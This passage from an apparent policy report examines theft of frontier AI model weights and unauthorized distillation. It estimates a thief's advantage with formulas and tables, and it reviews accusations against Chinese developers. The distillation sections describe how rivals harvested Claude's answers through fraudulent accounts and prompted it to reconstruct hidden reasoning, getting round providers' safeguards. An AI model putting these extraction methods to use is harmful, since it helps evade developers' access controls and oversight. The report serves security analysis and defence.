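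Brundage agreed with part of this. He thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and that a laboratory that lost half its speed to security could not compete. The same slowdown does take up a larger share of a short lead. A laboratory that gives up 10% of its pace loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If its rivals keep their pace, an 18-month lead would last 15 years, but a four-month lead would last a little over three. At half speed, the four-month lead would be gone in eight months. Aschenbrenner assumed a long lead and near-certain theft when he framed the choice as 90% of the pace or nothing, and R1 cast doubt on the long lead.

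But Brundage thought R1 was a poor guide to later models. GPT-4.5 had cost much more to train, and he expected a single training run to soon cost more than the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. As training gets more expensive, theft becomes more attractive.

The same comparison suggests that o1's weights were hardly worth stealing for a state that had a company like DeepSeek. The final training runs for V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million in computing, while RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for one standard operation by a leading state hacking group. Such a state could have trained a model close to o1 for less than that upper limit. A state without such a company would first have needed the staff and the chips, which cost far more than the training runs.

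Brundage also reversed Aschenbrenner's priorities. He would protect weights and accept the loss of most algorithmic secrets, because someone can pass on a secret in a sentence or two. Weights fill terabytes, and few employees need direct access to them, so a laboratory can restrict what leaves its data centres. He would reserve the strictest protection for a few models, but he wanted laboratories to develop the technology for it before they needed it. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted four months, which counts in favour of his priorities.

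Later events show that a few months can matter. A thief who took Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had nearly five months before GLM-5.3 came out to attack flaws that defenders had not yet fixed. The same lead would have been far less worth protecting if the model had only written better essays.

### Does computing power decide who leads?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave another response in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in late January 2025, arguing that DeepSeek's progress was roughly what people should have expected. V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a lower training cost. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality fell about fourfold each year, so after most of a year, matching the leading American models should cost three to four times less. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another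 factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been on trend.

Amodei thought R1 was cheap because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could make a good reasoning model. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. After that, the leaders would need millions of chips, and well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting them.

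The commentary in Just Security agreed that more efficient training made computing power more important, and added that R1 mainly changed who could download a capable model. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued instead that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips. Amodei, however, did not think that scarcity had driven DeepSeek's innovations, because the company reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and he guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many.

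Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei's claim that V3 was on trend rests on his own estimates and on a training cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he gave only as a few tens of millions of dollars. Later evidence partly supports him. On public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the time of R1 and then lengthened, as expected if reasoning models were briefly easy to copy. But the lag on Epoch AI's index held steady, and by late 2026 companies on both sides of the export controls were still producing strong reasoning models.

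Amodei's essay also left theft out of its forecast that, if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have models smarter than almost all humans. The forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which shared the essay, objected that China and several other countries would by default be able to steal the first such models almost immediately. Export controls can stop a country from training a model but not from copying its weights. One reader replied that China probably wouldn't have enough chips to run the stolen model on a competitive scale.

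### What could a near peer do with stolen weights?

The value of stolen weights depends on how well the thief can use them. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives Russia as an example of a country that would struggle to make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Weights are worth more to a country with large data centres and engineers who can adapt an unfamiliar model. R1 was good evidence that China had such engineers.

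A capable rival arguably makes theft more dangerous. A rival that is close behind gains less from each copy of the stolen model, because its own models are nearly as good, but it can run many more copies and make better use of them. Suppose one country is 18 months behind and can run 1,000 copies of a stolen model, while another is four months behind and can run 50,000. If the benefit is roughly the lead multiplied by the number of copies, the second country gains about 11 times as much as the first. This rule is crude, and it implies that the benefit disappears once the rival has fully caught up.

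A near peer could also improve the weights it stole. Aschenbrenner had dismissed the threat of GPT-4 being stolen because the thief would lack the recipe, but after January 2025 part of a recipe was public. DeepSeek had turned a base model into a reasoning model for $294,000. A thief with similar staff could try the same on a closed laboratory's base model, perhaps a larger one than it could afford to train. Publishing the method made stolen base models more useful to skilled thieves. Stealing a base model probably saves less now, because leading laboratories spend much more on reasoning training than DeepSeek did.

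A country that is only four months behind can wait four months rather than steal weights and risk exposure or retaliation. Its reason to steal is strongest when those months matter most, as they would if AI were about to speed up AI research. Aschenbrenner worried about this case in 2024, although he imagined the thief starting from much further behind.

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart asked why security still matters if China is catching up and publishing most of its weights. Her answer was sabotage, which is a reason to protect laboratories even without a capability gap. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, progress could compound so quickly that a laboratory might never recover from a few weeks of disruption. Two countries with equally good models would then have strong reasons to damage each other's. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post from the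 same year, also warned that sabotage alone could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Protecting against sabotage requires partly different measures from protecting against theft. Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre makes it harder to copy terabytes of weights, but it does nothing to stop an attacker from corrupting the training data. Thiergart's argument therefore supports strict control over who can change a laboratory's systems more than it supports measures that only stop copying.

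The steady release of strong models from China in 2025 and 2026 confirms that several companies there could use stolen weights. It doesn't show that anyone has tried to steal them, or that a state would give them to those companies.

### Did laboratories raise or lower their security?

Some people thought R1 changed little because leaks remained the main danger, regardless of which models were free to download. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, argued that companies needed SL5 to withstand the most capable states, and that reaching it could take five years of research and a partnership with government. On this view, a free model from last year's frontier makes little difference because the weights that need protecting are those of future models, which could do far more damage.

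This is a good reason to start long projects early, but GLM-5.3 weakens the claim that leaks matter more than anything else. Its release gave the public advanced hacking ability without any break-in, so better security at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have prevented it. Guarding weights can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until another developer publishes a model that has it.

Laboratories have acted more as if they fear leaks than as if secrecy is pointless. In 2024, Aschenbrenner noted that Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0 on its own security scale, where level 3 meant being able to hold off a country like North Korea. Anthropic added limits on outbound traffic four months after R1's release. Outside estimates put the leading companies at around SL3, although Thiergart thought in 2025 that some were much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from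 across the industry who want to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years.

None of this shows that R1 made companies more careful. Anthropic ties its protections to what its own models can do, so it would probably have raised them anyway. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind and RAND use different scales, so Anthropic's new controls are the clearest evidence that protection increased. The evidence fits Brundage's description of companies adding protection gradually, as far as they think they can afford.

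The burden on laboratories is still the main obstacle to stricter security. Thiergart said that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce laboratories' productivity too much, and that government security clearances take too long. She also said it was an open question whether a laboratory could serve customers at all under SL5. R1 made this burden harder for companies to accept, because a laboratory with a lead of a few months has less time to lose.

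## Can a rival copy a closed model from its answers?

A rival can copy some of a closed model's skills by collecting its answers and training a different model on them, a method developers call distillation. Since January 2025, American companies and government agencies have accused several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress, and the Chinese government calls the method normal practice. A rival that can get most of a model's useful skills this way has less reason to steal the weights.

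### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as DeepSeek did with R1. Companies object when a competitor distils their model without permission, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms of service.

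The developer first chooses the prompts. A student improves mainly at the kinds of work its examples cover, so the developer wants many prompts about the skills the student lacks. A typical prompt, according to Anthropic, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. This would look ordinary from a single customer, but Anthropic became suspicious when it received tens of thousands of variations.

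Next, the developer sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers and discards the poor ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Straits Times article based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A team pays for each answer once and can then train any number of models on it.

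The training works much like pretraining, with the teacher's answers in place of ordinary text. The student predicts each token of a stored answer, and the computer adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token more likely. For an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ)

where p(yₜ) is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher produced at position t. The loss would be zero if the student were certain to give the same answer.

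A richer version also uses the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model picks a token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. The loss is then

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

where qₜ(v) and pₜ(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at position t. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to one word and 30% to another. The text shows the student only the word the teacher picked, while the probabilities show that the other was a reasonable choice too. The student therefore learns more from each answer. A closed service usually returns only the text, or the probabilities of a few leading candidates, but someone with the weights can compute all of them.

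Developers of closed models often hide a reasoning model's reasoning or show only a summary of it, so a student model trained on the final answers has to learn for itself how to reach them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A reconstruction may differ from the model's actual reasoning, but it can still be useful training text.

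The teacher can also grade the student's work. It marks each attempt at a task against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a computer could check, but no simple program can mark a business report. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to mark such work. A developer can also have the teacher write new tasks for the student to practise on. In both cases the student produces its own solutions, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher's.

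### How it compares with stealing the weights

Collecting answers is cheap compared with training a leading model. If a rival collects 20 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, and the provider charges $25 per million tokens, the bill is $1 million. Long tasks cost more, because providers also charge for the text a model reads. The rival still has to train its own model on the answers. That requires a capable base model, and leading base models are now very large, with Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion weights.

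| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the copy | A different model that has learned some of the original's skills | The original model |
| Cost | Fees for the answers, plus training the student | The break-in (up to $10 million for a standard state operation, in RAND's scheme), plus the cost of running the model |
| Chance of detection | High for large campaigns, because the developer handles every request | Depends on the intruder's skill and the laboratory's monitoring |
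| Repeatability | Possible with each new public model, as long as access lasts | Each new model requires copying another file, which is easier if the intruder still has access |
| What the rival must already have | A good base model, training chips and engineers | The architecture, working code and enough chips to run the model |
| What is lost | Hidden reasoning, most output probabilities, and skills the service refuses to show | Little, apart from software the developer keeps separately |

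Distillation also can't start until a model is available to customers. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, so a thief could have used it while ordinary customers couldn't collect its answers.

A large campaign is hard to hide from the developer, and Anthropic says it detected one by the Chinese company MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. Small projects are much easier to miss. The Shanghai project used five thousand answers, which would be a tiny share of any large provider's traffic.

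The danger specific to distillation is that it could make an open-weight model more capable. Anthropic argues that distilled models are especially dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but safeguards are weak on any open-weight model.

### Accusations and replies

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence". In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

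DeepSeek's published recipe counts partly against the first accusation, because R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users. But OpenAI's answers could still have been elsewhere in DeepSeek's training data.

Anthropic published much more detailed claims on 23 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators on 10 June, which Kundu describes in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

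| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using software tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Coding |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic said the campaign was meant to give Alibaba's Qwen models some of Mythos Preview's abilities. Ordinary accounts couldn't use Mythos Preview then, so the campaign could have copied only the abilities that Anthropic's public models also had.

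The counts measure how hard the companies tried but not how much they gained. DeepSeek's total is less than 1% of the exchanges in the February accusation, but a few thousand good reasoning examples might help a student model more than millions of routine programming answers. Outsiders can't check the counts or the attributions because Anthropic holds the records. It says it traced the accounts with high confidence, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls.

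The most disputed accusation came from Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who said on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. AI experts called the claims reckless and complained about the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that if the claim were true, his company had trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's.

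Xian's count leaves out the few days in June when Claude Fable 5 was first available. Anthropic released it on 9 June and withdrew it after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. Even with those days, Moonshot would not have had time to pretrain a model of K3's size on Fable's answers, so Fable can't be the main source of K3's general ability. But Moonshot did have time for a late round of fine-tuning. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

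The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is further evidence that K3 may have been distilled from some version of Claude, though not necessarily Fable. However, text written by Claude is also common on the public web, so K3 could have picked up some of this behaviour there.

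Moonshot had denied rumours of this the day before Kratsios made his claim. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that the head of Moonshot's enterprise business credited the improvement to original changes in K3's architecture. Moonshot says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its previous generation, K2. OpenAI has accused Moonshot of distillation, but the same article reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball, who attacked K3 for undermining the business of closed developers, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

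On 8 September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

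China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would respond to any action against its companies. The reply doesn't address whether the companies used fraudulent accounts.

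Several Chinese developers probably collected American models' answers in bulk. Several competing American companies have accused them of it, and Chinese researchers have openly published smaller projects of the same kind. In one, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. It is much less clear how much the bulk collection improved the developers' models.

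### What governments and developers have done

Distillation is not illegal in itself, The Straits Times notes, and some experts who defended Moonshot pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. American officials have therefore focused on covert, large-scale collection, which they say can amount to theft of intellectual property. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. No company had been added for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

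Commerce Department officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. A policy package that eight Chinese agencies published in January 2026 encourages distillation for industrial uses, though it does not tell companies to distil American models. Reuters reported that some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

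A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November could do more to limit the companies, although it concerns chips. It requires a licence for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some operators already providing it have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Training a student model on millions of answers takes computing power, so a chip shortage makes the answers less useful.

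Closed developers have acted more directly against copying. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic has built systems to detect patterns typical of distillation, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival without making them worse for customers. In October it restricted customers' ability to edit conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou.

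### Do distilled models fail on new or long tasks?

Distillation should help less with new or long tasks than with short, familiar ones. A student trained only on a teacher's successful answers sees few mistakes, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own. Suppose the student makes an error on 1% of the steps in a 32-step task. If it recovers immediately, it gets about a third of a step wrong per task on average. If an error ruins every later step, it gets almost five wrong. Reinforcement learning should reduce the problem, because the student makes its own mistakes and learns which recoveries work.

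Kimi K3's results fit this expectation. It did well on general benchmarks but was much worse than the leading American models at building exploits and completing long attacks. The Decoder suggests its exploit results were weak because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers could match Claude at programming without learning to attack software.

The British and American testers who measured K3 didn't test this explanation. K3 also scored higher on exploits than GLM-5.2, a model from another of the accused companies. Neither developer has published how much of its training data came from American models. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into programming.

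GLM-5.3 is a better test of whether a model can later gain the skills it is missing. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit scores through further training that included practice in controlled environments. A developer can therefore train a model in skills that a closed service refuses to show, at least in hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. Dangerous biology would be harder to practise this way, because checking the results requires a laboratory.

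GLM-5.3 was still weak at long attacks, as K3 had been. Distillation could contribute to that, but so could less training on long tasks or a smaller base model. Open-weight models also have a longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones, but tuning to public tests would produce that gap with or without distillation. A convincing test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with the closed model's answers and one without, and compare them on unfamiliar work.

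### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation?

An American official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side quantified distillation's contribution. Accusers since 2025 have reported numbers of accounts, exchanges and tokens, but these can't be converted into months of progress.

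A delay at Z.ai gives a very rough estimate of how much safeguards against distillation slow a rival. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that the company planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One unnamed source said the model was late partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. Z.ai then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, although the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The delay before the chip rule was therefore at most about two months, and the safeguards caused only part of it.

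Two months would be a large share of a four-month lag, but the estimate rests on one source and one model, and it could be wrong in either direction. Z.ai might have collected most of the answers it needed before the safeguards improved, in which case the delay understates how much Z.ai relied on those answers. Or GLM-5.5 might be late mainly because it is far larger than its predecessors, at roughly 3 trillion weights. During the delay, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights.

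Blocking did no visible damage to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, however. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they had disrupted attempts to copy their models, and linked those attempts to Moonshot or people associated with it. K3.1 Pro still came out in November with a shorter lag than K3's, though Moonshot may have collected its training data before the disruption.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave one reason to expect that blocking distillation would have small effects at first. He told Lin that it mainly hurts post-training, the stage after pretraining, and therefore the smaller releases between flagships. Losing access to computing power would hurt the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. If he is right, distillation can speed up the last part of catching up but can't replace the base model.

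In 2024, the Shanghai researchers also warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies they copy. A student model can't copy a breakthrough until a teacher model has made it, so distillation can shorten a lag but is unlikely to end it. Kratsios similarly argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting and preventing distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

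### Does blocking distillation make theft more attractive?

Distillation lowers the value of theft because it gives a rival a better model without stealing. In the earlier example of 100 programming jobs, a thief who could already complete 60 gained 15 by stealing a closed model. If a company in that position can reach 70 by training on the closed model's answers, stealing the weights adds only five, which the company might not think worth the risk of a break-in. If it then publishes its improved model, criminals who could not have run a distillation campaign also gain less from theft.

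Blocking distillation reverses this. If the company is stuck at 60, the stolen weights are worth 15 jobs again. They would also replace the lost teacher, because whoever held them could generate as many answers as their chips allowed, with the full reasoning and all the output probabilities, and the developer couldn't detect it or cut them off. Hiding a model's reasoning from customers also gives a thief more to gain, because a stolen copy can produce that reasoning.

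If the chip rule prevents a company from pretraining a larger base model, the company would benefit more from stealing one, but it would also have fewer chips for running the stolen model and generating training data.

Some companies that distil would probably not turn to theft. Distillation breaks a contract, while breaking into a laboratory is a serious crime that could bring the sanctions Bessent threatened. Developers that ask their regulator which uses of foreign models are acceptable seem to want to follow the rules. They also have lawful options, such as practice in controlled environments like those Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. Still, theft is a real possibility. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

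The risk of encouraging theft is a poor reason to leave distillation unblocked. Buying a model's answers is much easier than copying its guarded weights, so blocking distillation leaves rivals with a harder route. But if a laboratory blocks distillation while guarding its weights poorly, its most capable rivals have a stronger reason to try to steal them.

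## How much does a theft add, and for how long?

Based on the lags that researchers measured in 2026, someone who steals a recently released closed model has, for roughly three to six months, a better model than anyone can download. The advantage shrinks as new open-weight models come out. A theft is worth much more if the thief can steal each new model as well, if the developer hasn't yet released the stolen model, or if that model has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has.

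### A simple calculation

The size of the advantage depends on how fast closed models improve, how far behind open-weight models are, and how old the stolen model is. The formula below is only illustrative because it assumes steady progress. Suppose the best closed model gains *g* points a month on an index such as ECI, and the best open-weight model matches each score *L* months later. The stolen model was released *a* months ago and was the best closed model at the time.

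On the day of the theft, the best open-weight model is gL points below the closed frontier, and the stolen model is ga points below it. The stolen model is therefore g(L − a) points better than the open one. Its score stays the same while open-weight models gain g points a month, so after t months the advantage has fallen to

g(L − a − t)

which reaches zero after L − a months. On a chart, the shrinking advantage forms a triangle. Its area is the total that the thief gets:

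g(L − a)² / 2

The unit is the point-month. A model that is one point better for one month gives one point-month, and so does a model that is two points better for half a month.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises 15 points a year, so g is 1.25 points a month. The scores in its table give a similar rate of about 1.1 points a month, from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. If the lag is four months and the stolen model is one month old, the thief starts with an advantage of 3.75 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The advantage lasts three months and adds up to 5.6 point-months.

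The lag may be longer for hacking, as Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* suggests. With a lag of seven months, the thief starts 7.5 points ahead, keeps some advantage for six months and gets 22.5 point-months in total. That is four times the total for the shorter lag, because the thief starts twice as far ahead and stays ahead for six months instead of three.

The table repeats the calculation for other lags, always for a one-month-old model. The last two rows use the 12-to-24-month lead over China that Anthropic says the United States and its allies might secure by restricting chips and distillation. Open-weight models would trail by that much only if the best ones kept coming from China and no American company released a better one.

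| Lag | Basis | Starting advantage (points) | Duration (months) | Total (point-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for early 2026 | 3.75 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 6 months | The same average without the allowance for noise | 6.25 | 5 | 15.6 |
| 7 months | Barry's upper figure for hacking | 7.5 | 6 | 22.5 |
| 9 months | Middle of the estimates from private benchmarks | 10 | 8 | 40 |
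| 12 months | Lower end of Anthropic's range | 13.75 | 11 | 75.6 |
| 24 months | Upper end of Anthropic's range | 28.75 | 23 | 330.6 |

Errors in the lag change the totals far more than errors in the pace of progress do. Setting g to 1.1 instead of 1.25 lowers every total by 12%. Setting the lag to six months instead of four nearly triples the total, and the choice between those two figures depends only on how Epoch AI treats noise. A policy that lengthens the lag also makes theft more attractive. If open-weight models fell 12 months behind, a month-old closed model would be worth about 13 times as much to a thief as it is with a four-month lag.

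A thief also needs time to copy the file and get the model running. This delay has the same effect as stealing an older model. One month of preparation cuts the total by more than half, from 5.6 to 2.5 point-months, when the lag is four months, and by less than a third, from 22.5 to 15.6, when it is seven. A limit on outbound traffic could delay the thief much longer. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model takes nearly four months to copy. With a four-month lag, a thief who started on the day of release would finish about when open-weight models caught up.

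A laboratory can therefore make a theft nearly worthless by slowing it down. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI development scenario *AI 2027*, defines its version of RAND's security levels partly by whether a laboratory can withstand an attempt to steal its weights in under two months.

Open-weight models improve in jumps, so the advantage from a theft rarely shrinks smoothly. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and by Raschka's measure Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on 1 October would have had it for 34 days before a free equivalent existed. If open-weight models didn't improve before then, the thief would have kept the full advantage until 4 November and lost it all that day. That is worth twice as much as an advantage that starts at the same size and shrinks steadily to zero over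 the 34 days.

### Coming back for each new model

An intruder who keeps access to a laboratory's systems can copy each new model, so the advantage never runs out. Suppose the intruder takes the newest model every two months, always one month after its release. With a four-month lag, the advantage falls from 3.75 points just after each theft to 1.25 just before the next, and averages 2.5. The total over a year is 30 point-months, more than five times the total from a single theft. With a seven-month lag, the yearly total is 75 point-months, a little over three times the total from a single theft at that lag.

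Lasting access therefore adds relatively more when the lag is short, because each copy loses its value sooner. A laboratory with a four-month lead that finds and removes the intruder after the first copy prevents about four-fifths of the year's loss. Good detection is very valuable in that case, even if the laboratory can't keep every intruder out.

Spies have kept access to other targets for more than a year. In the 2024 interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, described the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019. Hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' software updates, which 18,000 organisations installed. They then attacked more than 200 of these organisations and kept their access undetected for about 14 months. But they were copying emails, documents and certificates,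 which are tiny compared with model weights. Someone who copied terabytes from a laboratory every two months would be easier to notice.

Dean expects a laboratory's government to discover such a theft quickly. In his scenario, China is about six months behind when it steals the best American model in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month, and the laboratory tightens its security but needs about a year to reach a level that would keep out the most capable states. Banerjee agrees that attackers might have only one chance before laboratories react, but wouldn't be surprised if they had many. No public case settles this, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although a few models had leaked.

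### Stealing a model before its release

In the formula, an unreleased model has a negative age, so a is −2 if a thief takes it two months before release. With a four-month lag, the advantage lasts six months and totals 22.5 point-months, the same as for a month-old model with a seven-month lag. If the developer held the model for 114 days, as the SemiAnalysis researchers assumed Anthropic did with Mythos, a thief who took it as soon as training ended would get about 37.5 point-months, almost seven times the total for a month-old model with the same four-month lag.

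The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that theft matters most when the model is unreleased. A Chinese company could use stolen unreleased models to speed up its own research or to train smaller, cheaper models that need fewer restricted chips. The benefits of both uses would last longer than the formula allows, because the research results and smaller models would remain useful after open-weight models had overtaken the stolen one.

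The effect on research could be larger than everything else in the calculation. Banerjee imagines a thief taking a model that makes AI research five times as fast. Suppose the thief starts four months of research behind the leader, who does five months of research in each calendar month. Without the stolen model, the thief does one, so after three months it is 16 months of research behind. With the stolen model, and enough chips to use it as fully as the leader does, the thief is still four months behind, so the theft has added 12 months of research.

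But the factor of five is hypothetical. The gain depends on how much faster the thief can work with the stolen model than with the best free one. If the difference were 10%, three months of use would gain the thief about nine days. Dean expects a lead in research speed to compound in this way and thinks it will be a main reason for American laboratories to improve their security. In April 2025 he thought DeepSeek's success would make security less of a priority for them until then.

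### When a single ability is what counts

A lead of a few points on an index may be worth nothing to a thief who wants a model for one particular task, such as building a working exploit for an up-to-date browser. The theft is useful only while the stolen model can do that task and no free model can. For short hacking tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was hardly worth stealing once GLM-5.2 had matched it, while Mythos Preview kept its advantage for nearly five months.

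The formula still works on average if such abilities appear at random. Suppose one appears for every 15 points of progress, or about once a year. A 3.75-point advantage includes a new ability in a quarter of cases, and the thief then has it for an average of six weeks before open-weight models catch up. A 7.5-point advantage includes one in half of cases, for an average of three months. Doubling the remaining lead doubles both the chance of a new ability and the average time the thief has it, so it quadruples the average gain.

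But thefts differ widely in what they add. With the shorter lag, three thefts in four would bring no new ability, while a few would bring one that no downloadable model would have for months. A thief who knows which model has such an ability can wait for that model and gain much more than average. Anthropic revealed this information when it announced Mythos Preview, because it described what the model could do while keeping it from the public.

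When the interviewer asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value because better models soon replace them, he said this matters for economic competition between countries but not for abuse, his main worry. If someone can use a model to do something terrible, it doesn't help that its developer has a better one a few months later. In this report's terms, only free models can end that thief's advantage, and they do so by giving everyone the same ability. If the thief needs the ability only once, it matters little whether the advantage lasts two months or six.

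People disagree about how much damage an attacker could do in those months. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He had expected more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing risks rather than a step change. His evidence was that he saw little public sign of much change more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos Preview. He was replying to people such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states.

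Lambert revisited his claim on 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". He wrote that he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for a period of expensive repairs across the software industry. Disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders also produce them when they find and report flaws.

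GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect guide to what a thief could have done with Mythos Preview in April, because by the end of August the companies in Project Glasswing had had almost five months to fix flaws. But Lambert was discussing a release that would have made the model available to everyone, while a thief who kept it secret would have been a single attacker.

### What weights provide besides a higher score

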